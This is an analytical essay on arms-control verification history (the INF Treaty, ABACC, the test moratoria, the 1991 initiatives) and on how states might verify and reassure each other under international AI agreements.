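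Suppose k is 1, G is 40, S is 10 and δ is 0.99. If a secret effort has a 5% chance of success in each period, a 5% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the chance of success is 10%, the chance of detection must be about 22%. So a country needs closer watching if it has skilled scientists or seeks a more valuable weapon.

The second requirement is that inspection not make the inspecting state too strong. Suppose the two states have 100 to divide, and the inspected state could expect about 41 if it expelled the inspectors and armed. If the inspecting state expects 50 from a conflict, a deal is possible. But if its inspectors' discoveries raised that to more than about 59, no division would satisfy both.

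In this model, the two states could always reach a deal if inspectors learned only whether each was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. Neither state would be worse off militarily than without an agreement, and both would save money. Designers of AI inspections should therefore work as hard on limiting what inspectors learn as on detecting cheating.

"Why Arms Control Is So Rare", by Coe and Vaynman, bases its claim of rarity on how much arming has gone unrestrained, not on a count of agreements. Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three cases: Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

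Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the inspectors. It guarded Saddam Hussein's palaces most closely, along with the office responsible for his personal security, which had also hidden the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and this contributed to the invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Saddam refused full access only because it would have endangered his regime. That seems too strong, since they also report that Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended.

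Between the wars, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces because it would have revealed how dangerously low its stocks had run, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany, might then have stopped believing in it. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of battleships without anyone's permission. A ship's weight was harder for outsiders to judge, as Japan's oversized cruisers showed, but Coe and Vaynman treat such excesses as marginal.

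The superpowers had the same trouble with nuclear tests. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes, because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The Soviets believed that compulsory inspections would amount to espionage. Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, knowing that the Soviets would refuse.

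A government can also refuse inspectors because it doesn't want a deal. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that why adversaries negotiate at all is a prior question to how their agreements are enforced. In such a deadlock, even harmless inspections would not lead to an agreement.

### What makes a technology inspectable

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains it with two properties. The first is distinguishability, or how easily military uses can be told apart from civilian ones. If the two look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is integration, or how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting something that is used everywhere exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

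They sorted 24 weapon technologies into 29 cases, because some changed category over time. The table gives the number of cases in which states reached some kind of agreement.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | 2 of 2. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | 16 of 16, three of them only imposed on defeated countries. Example: warships |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | 3 of 6. Example: nuclear technology | 1 of 5. Example: cyber weapons |

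By this count, arms control does not look rare, since states have agreed on something in 22 of 29 cases. However, the count includes technologies for which an agreement restricted only one use, and states may have kept buying them in large quantities. In eight cases in the upper right box, states relied entirely on their own intelligence gathering to check compliance.

Vaynman and Volpe call the lower right box the "dead zone". Its only agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Anti-satellite weapons fell into this box in the 1970s, when a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States refused. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed to verify a ban could reveal too much about other American space systems.

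Nuclear technology is also hard to classify as civilian or military, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology is more isolated, so inspectors are less of a threat. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets from civilian nuclear plants. They didn't mention any wider military danger, and they saw a benefit in showing Moscow that they weren't building a bomb.

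Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because its purpose is hidden in software and it will spread through both armies and economies. But they are extrapolating from other technologies. AI is not among their 29 cases, which exclude technologies that only form part of a weapon or improve its performance, as much of military AI does. They also find that states can sometimes control a technology like nuclear technology by choosing a narrow part of it that inspectors can check. Training the most advanced models might be such a part of AI.

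### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil competed for leadership in South America, and both developed nuclear technology under military governments. Both refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. International inspectors visited some of their plants but not the most sensitive ones. In November 1983 Argentina announced that it had learned to enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a plant in Patagonia that it had kept secret. Brazil's navy was secretly working on enrichment too. Neither country built a bomb, but each had reason to wonder whether the other would.

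The rivalry had begun to ease before then. In 1979 Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná River, and the next year the Argentine and Brazilian military governments agreed to cooperate on civilian nuclear technology. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. That November Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney met near the border at Foz do Iguaçu, declared their nuclear programmes peaceful and set up a joint working group.

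They then started showing each other their nuclear plants. Sarney visited Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, and Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's enrichment site at Iperó in April 1988. The visits brought each country's scientists into buildings that had recently been secret, though a presidential tour couldn't reveal whether any uranium was missing. They also carried little risk, because either government could have stopped them if the other had abused them. In 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a deep shaft at an air force base, which the military had apparently dug for nuclear tests.

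In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil renounced nuclear explosives of every kind and created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each plant keeps accounts of its nuclear material, which the national authorities report to ABACC. The agency then sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. They compare the plant's records with its reports, count and weigh containers, and take samples for analysis. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits. Most of the inspectors work for their own country's nuclear institutions the rest of the time, so they know the technology. If one country seriously breaches the agreement, the other may suspend or end it.

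If Argentina and Brazil inspected only each other, they could agree to hide something from everyone else. In December 1991 they therefore signed a further agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors work alongside ABACC's but reach their own conclusions.

The trade-off between inspection and secrecy remained. Brazil put screens around its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at a plant in Resende, saying it was protecting commercial secrets. In 2004 it argued with the IAEA over how much inspectors could see. They settled on an arrangement that let inspectors track how much uranium went in and came out without a full view of the machines.

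The nuclear rivalry ended mainly because of political change. The dam settlement, the return of civilian government and the presidents' visits all came before ABACC, and foreign suppliers were increasingly reluctant to sell nuclear technology to countries that did not accept full inspection. ABACC made the new relationship harder to reverse. A later government in either country could not easily have restarted a weapons programme at a declared plant without the other finding out, and neither country had to rely on the goodwill of the other's president.

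The United States and China have settled much less than Argentina and Brazil had, and each would be giving up something it has already built. They could still follow the same order, with visits first and inspections later. A visit to a data centre would prove little about what its chips were doing, but it could show both sides which questions an inspector would need to ask and which rooms the host would want to keep closed.

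### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a harder test, because the United States and the Soviet Union were still enemies when they negotiated it and had already deployed the weapons. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe while offering talks. When the missiles began arriving in November 1983, the Soviet negotiators walked out. The Pershing II missiles among them alarmed Moscow because they could reach Soviet targets in only minutes.

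Satellites could count silos, which had been enough for SALT I, but the INF missiles travelled on trucks and could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials then began to worry that Soviet inspectors might use the same right to learn about stealth aircraft and advanced radar in the United States. Critics inside the government called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviets inspect even a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether.

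The hardest problem was a Soviet factory that made both the banned SS-20 and the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had the same first stage and looked alike in their canisters, but opening every canister would have exposed the SS-25's secrets. American engineers instead built an X-ray device for the factory gate that measured the second stage, where the missiles differed, and revealed little else. The Soviets watched the device carefully and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

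President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors checked the initial declarations, watched the missiles being destroyed, made short-notice visits and kept a permanent watch outside one factory in each country. Inspections ended in 2001, after which each side relied on its own intelligence. Vaynman and Volpe see this time limit as another way of restricting what inspectors could learn.

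The American deployments gave Moscow a reason to trade, because it could get the Pershing IIs removed only by giving up missiles of its own. But they don't explain why it accepted inspectors, whom it had refused for decades. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet agencies had come to see their earlier fears of inspection as exaggerated. In August 1986 the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, warned the Politburo that inspections of forces in Europe would expose how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The civilian leaders overruled him. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that those who opposed inspectors had mostly been trying to hide weaknesses.

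Coe and Vaynman describe this as a change in how the Soviets judged the trade-off, but the leadership had also changed. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and control his generals, and inspections would help him do both. By early 1987 his government was offering more access than the United States wanted to give. This political change made inspection possible, and narrowing the inspections made the treaty acceptable to the Americans, who would otherwise have had to admit Soviet inspectors to their most secret sites. The X-ray device would have been of little use to Akhromeyev's side of the argument, and the Americans could not have relied on Gorbachev's goodwill to establish which missile was in the canister.

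The treaty collapsed in August 2019, when the United States withdrew. The United States had publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, and American officials later said the flight tests had begun in the late 2000s. Russia denied that the missile flew far enough to break the treaty, and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russia displayed the disputed missile's canister, but American officials stayed away because looking at a canister would not prove the missile's range. Meanwhile, China, which never joined the treaty, had built many missiles of the banned type.

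Inspectors might have helped settle the argument if they had still had access to Russian factories and test sites, but they could not have restored Moscow's interest in the treaty or removed Washington's worry about China. Detecting a violation also does not guarantee a response. NIPP (2026), the think tank that published Dodge and Hochberg's case against AI arms control, complains that Washington is slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. The five years between the accusation and the withdrawal partly support that complaint.

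### What inspectors could check in AI

An AI agreement could limit chips, the data centres that house them, the training of large models or the weapons that use AI. The table shows roughly how far methods for checking each have come.

| | Usable now | Proposed or in development | What a check might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Sales and export records; visits and video inspections | Chips that report their location or need a licence to keep working | Where a state keeps its computing power |
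| **Data centres** | Satellite images of large sites; on-site inspection | Tamper-proof cameras and sensors on power and network cables | Layout, customers and military work |
| **Training runs** | Declarations by developers; access to staff and records | Recording and rerunning parts of a computation without exposing it | Training methods, data and the model itself |
| **Deployed weapons** | Watching how armies use them | Very little | How a weapon works and how to defeat it |

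*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data-centre inspections as usable today, but they take a lot of labour and can't show what happens between visits. The paper also cites Brundage and colleagues' judgement that the most demanding kind of audit, with short-notice visits and tests designed to expose active deception, is not yet feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes on-site inspection as established but invasive, and remote video inspection as somewhat less established and less invasive. It suggests trying such methods first on American chip exports, where they would be useful even if no treaty followed.

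*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that many of the best technical solutions don't exist yet, but that physical access can often take their place. This is encouraging for detecting violations but less so for the trade-off between verification and secrecy, because a rival with secrets will resist granting more physical access.

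Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that engineers can ease this conflict. They judge that states could not verify rules on what data centres compute today, but could after about five years of serious effort. In one scheme, states would install simple, single-purpose devices in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides had checked and could trust. In principle, the devices would collect evidence of what the chips had done, and the shared centre would examine it and release only a verdict. As with the X-ray machine at the Soviet factory gate, inspectors would learn what they needed to check without seeing the rest.

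The two sides would first have to trust the equipment. Most advanced AI chips are American designs, so China would worry about hidden functions in a monitoring chip, and the United States would worry about any device that China supplied. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to fingerprint all the data entering and leaving a cluster of chips without any processor that both sides have to trust. The fingerprints would be raw evidence, and other tools would still have to show that the declared work matched what the chips had actually done and that the rules allowed it. The method also can't find undeclared clusters.

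Five years may be too long, because if AI advances as quickly as many of its developers expect, the models an agreement was meant to prevent could arrive before the equipment needed to verify compliance. But governments can build and test that equipment before they agree on any limit, and doing so would not bind them.

### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three jobs: watching the chips that states declare, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain manageable. If monitoring leaves doubts about a declared site, inspectors can have it switched off. New chips come from very few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest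 circuits.

Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed every one below that. Ten megawatts can run about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The next table shows why this size matters. Its training times assume that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum.

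| H100s | Power | What an observer might notice | Time to reach 10²⁵ calculations | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant on a fairly small building | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container | 8 years | 790 years |

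Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals to ban training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. A hidden site would need around 100,000 chips to break a limit of 10²⁷ within a year. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations needs the strictest rules. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could break a limit set at that level in ten months, and satellites would probably miss the site.

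Deliberate concealment makes this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state worked to disguise it. But the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Whistleblowers and intercepted messages could also reveal a site that satellites missed. As in the Coe and Vaynman model, detection doesn't have to be certain, only likely enough and early enough that cheating isn't worthwhile.

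### Whether frontier training stays separate

Supporters of a training limit say that the most advanced models need so much computing power that states could restrict their training and leave ordinary AI alone. A hospital that uses AI to read scans doesn't need 100,000 chips. If this is right, large training runs are more like uranium enrichment than like AI in general. They are hard to interpret from outside, but they happen in a few expensive places that inspectors could visit without inspecting the rest of the economy.

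The comparison is imperfect even now. A data centre that trains a model this month may serve millions of customers next month, possibly including armies. Developers also improve a model after its main training by having it attempt many tasks and rewarding the good attempts, and from the outside much of this looks like ordinary use. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review would therefore set a separate, much lower limit of 10²³ calculations on this later stage.

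Better algorithms would make a fixed limit on computing less effective over time. If they cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ calculations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over four years. A site with 10,000 chips could then train it in a month instead of eight years. Negotiators could lower the limit to keep up, but each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection. Training such models would gradually become as hard to inspect as the rest of AI.

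A state could also spread one training run over many places. If a hundred sites with 1,000 chips each could work together without losing much speed, they would match a site of 100,000, and none would be easy to spot from the air. Harack and colleagues assume that this will be practical and that algorithms will improve quickly, and still think verification could work. But their scheme would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, which would require more devices and inspectors and create more chances to expose something secret.

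An agreement could restrict research to slow improvements in algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers having inspectors check the code and data of training runs on monitored chips for forbidden methods. This could catch a state that developed a method in secret and then needed a large, declared data centre to use it, but not one that also did the training in secret. Inspectors who read training code would also see what developers most want to hide from competitors.

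These objections mostly limit how long a training cap would last, rather than rule one out. If states tracked every new chip, a cheating state would have to rely on chips it had hidden at the start, which would age and break. The hidden stock would become less dangerous over time only if the chips wore out faster than algorithms improved. A cap that inspectors could enforce for five years might still be worth having if safety researchers used the time well, but before accepting it, a government would want to know what would replace it.

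### Weapons that use AI

Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about weapons, rating detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a very limited extent today and to a limited extent after five years of work. Drones are harder to inspect than data centres because they move and their owners keep them close to other military secrets. An inspector who learned how a drone recognised targets might also learn how to fool it.

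Software makes the problem worse. An SS-20 could not become a different missile after it passed the factory gate, but a drone that requires a person to approve each strike may need only a software update to strike without approval. An inspection in the morning might therefore reveal nothing about what the drone could do that night. An understanding like the one Bessent reported from Shenzhen, that a human must be involved in military decisions, would be especially hard to check, because the human's involvement is part of a procedure and may leave no trace on the weapon.

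Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states may do better to limit behaviour than capabilities. They could agree, for example, not to use AI to attack each other's nuclear command systems. Each would then watch for attacks instead of inspecting the other's code. But a state would learn of a violation only after the damage was done, and it might not be sure who was responsible for a cyberattack.

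## How one side has moved first

When rivals can't agree on a treaty, one of them can still limit its own programme without negotiating and invite the other to follow. It can choose a step small enough that it won't suffer much if the rival ignores it. But the rival may take advantage, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after President Nixon gave up the American one. The superpowers also tried unilateral restraint several times with nuclear weapons, and the results varied.

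### Small steps that invite a reply

The psychologist Charles Osgood worked out the best-known scheme for moving first in the early 1960s and called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a talk in which he found some hope in the arms race, because each superpower was set up to respond to the other's military moves and might respond to a conciliatory move too.

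A government that follows Osgood's scheme announces a step before taking it, explains that it is part of a policy of reducing tension, and invites the rival to respond. As the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* describes it, each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country, but large enough to convince the rival that something has changed. If the rival responds with a comparable step, the next one can be bigger. If it doesn't, the government keeps taking small steps for a while, because a rival that expects tricks may not believe the first. For example, a state might pull one division back from a border, then another, and withdraw a whole army only after its neighbour has pulled back troops too.

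The difficulty is that a step safe enough for an honest government to take may also be safe for a dishonest one. For example, a state preparing to invade could pull back one division if it could return the division before the attack.

### What makes a step convincing

A costly signal is an act that shows peaceful intent because a hostile state would lose too much by taking it. Kydd's (2000) central result in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* is that trustworthy states can use such signals to reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

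To see why, suppose a trustworthy state has the stag hunt payoffs used earlier: 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. An untrustworthy state has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, so it gets 2 from mutual restraint and 3 from racing alone. Neither state knows which kind its rival is. If they had to settle everything in one decision, a trustworthy state would hold back only if it thought its rival was at least 50% likely to do the same.

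Now suppose the two states can first make a smaller decision that carries a share *a* of the total stakes. They choose at the same time, and each sees what the other did before making the second decision, which carries the rest. A trustworthy state holds back in the second decision only if both held back in the first, while an untrustworthy state always races in the second. The chance that the rival is trustworthy is *t*. If only trustworthy states are expected to hold back in the first decision, the payoffs are as follows.

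| | Hold back at the start | Race at the start |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy state** | 3t + (1 − t)(1 − a) | 1 + ta |
| **Untrustworthy state** | 1 + 2t − a | 1 + 2ta |

A trustworthy state does better by holding back if the size of the step, *a*, is at most 2t, while an untrustworthy state does better by racing if *a* is at least 2t / (1 + 2t). A step between 2t / (1 + 2t) and 2t builds trust, because only a trustworthy state would take it.

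| Chance that the rival is trustworthy | Smallest convincing step | Largest step an honest state would risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% of the stakes | 20% |
| 20% | 29% | 40% |
| 30% | 38% | 60% |

Two honest states can begin to cooperate even when each thinks the other is probably dishonest. But the less they trust each other, the narrower the range of step sizes that will work, and a government that can't measure the stakes may easily choose a step outside that range. The steps Osgood proposed may be too small to convince anyone.

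A larger reward for betrayal can leave no first step that an honest state would risk but an untrustworthy one would not fake. Suppose racing alone were worth 10 to an untrustworthy state instead of 3, and the chance that its rival was trustworthy were 20%. The untrustworthy state would then fake any first step smaller than about 43% of the stakes, while an honest state would still risk no more than 40%.

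Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found support for it, though the participants had much less to lose than governments do.

### The moratorium of 1958

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if nobody else tested. It risked little by going first, because it had just finished a series of tests while the United States was about to begin one, and the Soviet Union could resume if the others carried on. It resumed testing that autumn.

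The announcement nevertheless put Washington under great political pressure, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Radioactive fallout from tests had alarmed people around the world. President Eisenhower was already interested in a halt to testing, partly for appearances' sake. In 1954 he had told his advisers that accepting one could put the Russians "on the spot".

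Eisenhower first wanted to know whether anyone could detect cheating. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three hurried through a last round of tests and then stopped. The Soviet announcement probably helped bring about the American one, but more through public opinion than through trust.

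The moratorium lasted almost three years while negotiators argued about inspections. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though it didn't. France tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961, in the middle of a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union began testing again. It carried out 59 tests that year, including one with the force of more than 50 million tons of TNT.

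The Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned that the moratorium was delaying new weapons and endangering the country, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In a March 1962 address, the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), President Kennedy said the Soviets had prepared their new tests in secret for months. They had now carried out 30 tests of weapons of about a megaton or more, he said, compared with 20 by the United States before the moratorium. Kennedy said the new tests had not in themselves given the Soviet Union superiority, but he worried about what another series might achieve if the United States stood still.

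The United States could reverse its own restraint, but not quickly. It resumed underground tests within about two weeks of the Soviet Union's return to testing, but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union. Kennedy said laboratories could not be kept on standby because the best scientists would not concentrate on an experiment that might never happen. He vowed never again to offer a moratorium without inspection.

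The moratorium left each side free to prepare for nuclear tests, and outsiders could not easily see the preparations. A state that planned to resume testing could therefore choose the moment and start well ahead of one that had waited. In 1961 this was a bigger problem for the United States than undetected tests, because both sides could see large explosions in the atmosphere.

### Kennedy's pledge in 1963

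Fifteen months after that vow, Kennedy made a narrower offer without asking for inspectors. On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He called this "no substitute for a formal binding treaty" but hoped it would help achieve one, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts that the Soviet government broadcast a translation of the whole speech.

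On 2 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished in ten days. On 5 August, eight weeks after Kennedy's speech, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

Kennedy risked another surprise like the one in 1961. But the United States could detect atmospheric tests from outside the Soviet Union, and it had finished a large atmospheric series of its own in 1962. It could also still test underground, where it was far ahead, with 57 tests in 1962 to the Soviet Union's one. The pledge applied only as long as no other state tested in the atmosphere, although preparing to respond might again have taken months. To win the military's support for the treaty, Kennedy promised an aggressive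 programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*.

In the Belfer Center's article, the nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn treats the episode as a success for Osgood's method. Kennedy knew Osgood's book on the subject, and Bunn says the pledge led directly to the treaty. The two powers also made reciprocal cuts in nuclear material production, defence budgets and troops in Central Europe.

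The order of events makes the pledge look less decisive. Khrushchev had already accepted an April proposal for high-level talks in Moscow, and Kennedy announced those talks in the same speech. The United States had suggested a ban limited to the atmosphere several times since 1959, so the offer alone does not explain why the Soviets changed their minds. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, which was building a bomb, and worried that West Germany might get one. A limited ban also spared him the foreign inspectors he hated.

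Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. But he had diplomatic reasons to be generous, and he was praising the whole speech, in which Kennedy also asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. The pledge probably sped up an agreement that both sides already had reasons to want, though Kennedy's tone may have helped as much as the pledge did.

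The treaty changed where the three powers tested more than how often. The totals below come from yearly counts in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*.

| Tests by the United States, Soviet Union and Britain | Atmosphere or under water | Underground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1953–1962** | 416 | 92 | 508 |
| **1963** | 4 | 43 | 47 |
| **1964–1973** | 0 | 566 | 566 |

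The earlier decade includes the moratorium, which lowers its total. Even so, the treaty didn't stop the development of nuclear weapons. It did greatly reduce fallout, although France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

Later moratoria show how much the response to a unilateral halt depends on the other government. The Soviet Union stopped testing on its own from August 1985 to February 1987. The United States kept testing, with 14 tests in 1986, and the Soviet Union resumed with 23 in 1987. When Moscow stopped again in October 1991, the United States followed a year later. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, reviewed in October 2025, neither country had conducted a nuclear test explosion since. Moscow took much the same step both times, but by 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed and the United States had less reason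 to develop new warheads.

### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He took bombers off alert, cancelled several new missiles and challenged the Soviet Union to do something comparable.

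Eight days later President Mikhail Gorbachev promised to destroy Soviet nuclear artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and nuclear mines. He also promised to remove tactical weapons from ships and submarines, take bombers off alert and stop nuclear testing for a year. Bush and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced further steps in January 1992. Together these pledges became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

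According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear security, the initiatives led to the withdrawal of perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) reports that the total American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. Neither side was legally obliged to keep its promises, and neither had a right to check whether the other had kept its own. American officials later accused Russia of failing to keep all of its promises, but without inspections or agreed counts it was hard to establish what weapons Russia still had.

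Bush risked little. The Soviet Union's military alliance in Eastern Europe had dissolved that July, so short-range weapons based in Germany would have landed mostly on countries that were no longer enemies. The United States could also have stopped at any point before it destroyed the warheads, and it kept the option of redeploying some of them. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, report that officials insisted on storing many warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles, and that the government did not decide to retire them until 2010.

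Gorbachev replied so quickly that Bush's announcement almost certainly prompted him. But Moscow already had its own reasons to act. In August, hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and by the end of December the Soviet Union had broken up. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* says Bush worried that the Kremlin might lose control of its arsenal. Sokov and Potter find that Moscow shared this worry, particularly about tactical weapons in the Caucasus and Central Asia. A treaty would probably have taken too long, since the one on long-range weapons signed that July had taken nine years.

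For a few months, both governments feared the same weapons for similar reasons. Bush's move was weak evidence of good American intentions, because even a hostile American government might have wanted Soviet warheads out of unstable regions. It worked because Gorbachev needed an opportunity to act more than he needed proof of those intentions.

### Promising not to use a decisive lead

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if it seemed about to gain overwhelming power from AI. They worry that a frightened rival might attack first to stop it. By restraint they mean choosing not to threaten another country's survival, or "trample" it, even if AI made that easy. The United States could show this restraint while developing AI as fast as it liked. If rivals believed it would do so, they would have less reason to attack, and perhaps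 less reason to race.

Two problems make the promise hard to believe. A loss that matters to a country today may seem trivial once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. Leaders also get replaced or change their minds, so a government that is sincere now may not be sincere once it has the power to dominate. Patell and Guest sort the signals a state can send by when the state bears the loss.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example in AI | Weakness |
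|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| **Sunk cost** | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI follow rules | An aggressive state would pay too |
| **Installment cost** | Later, whatever it does | Funding that research for years | An aggressive state would pay too |
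| **Reducible cost** | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Chips held in another country | The cost may be too small to matter |

In the paper's model, suppose domination is worth 100 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one, and that a war to prevent it would leave each side 20 worse off. A restrained state would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would accept up to 120, because it would avoid the war and dominate its rival later. No sunk cost can therefore distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one. Kydd's condition fails here because the aggressive state is willing to give up more to look peaceful.

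Tying hands can also work if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 100. Even an aggressive state would then keep it, so the rival wouldn't need to know which kind of state it faced. But a penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country benefited, and foreign governments would have little leverage over a state that no longer needed them.

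Patell and Guest think a rival is easier to reassure if it is unsure what will happen. Suppose Beijing sees a 50% chance that AI can give anyone decisive power, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first if so, and a 50% chance that Washington would then trample China. Together these put the chance of China being trampled at 12.5%. Persuading Beijing to halve its last estimate would cut that to about 6%, which might make an attack not worth the risk. The reassurance also needs to last only until China catches up or the balance of power changes in some other way.

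### What the United States could offer

The measures Patell and Guest propose range from ordinary diplomacy to machines that don't yet exist.

| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Weakness they admit |
|---|---|---|
| **Regular diplomacy** | Keeps showing what officials want | Talk is cheap, and says little about behaviour after a shift in power |
| **Rules in model specifications** | AI systems refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty | Users can get round the rules, and developers can change them |
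| **Limits built into chips** | Hardware blocks dangerous capabilities | May take several years, and permitted research could still produce weapons |
| **Appointments** | Leaders have a record of caution about force | People may change once they have more power |
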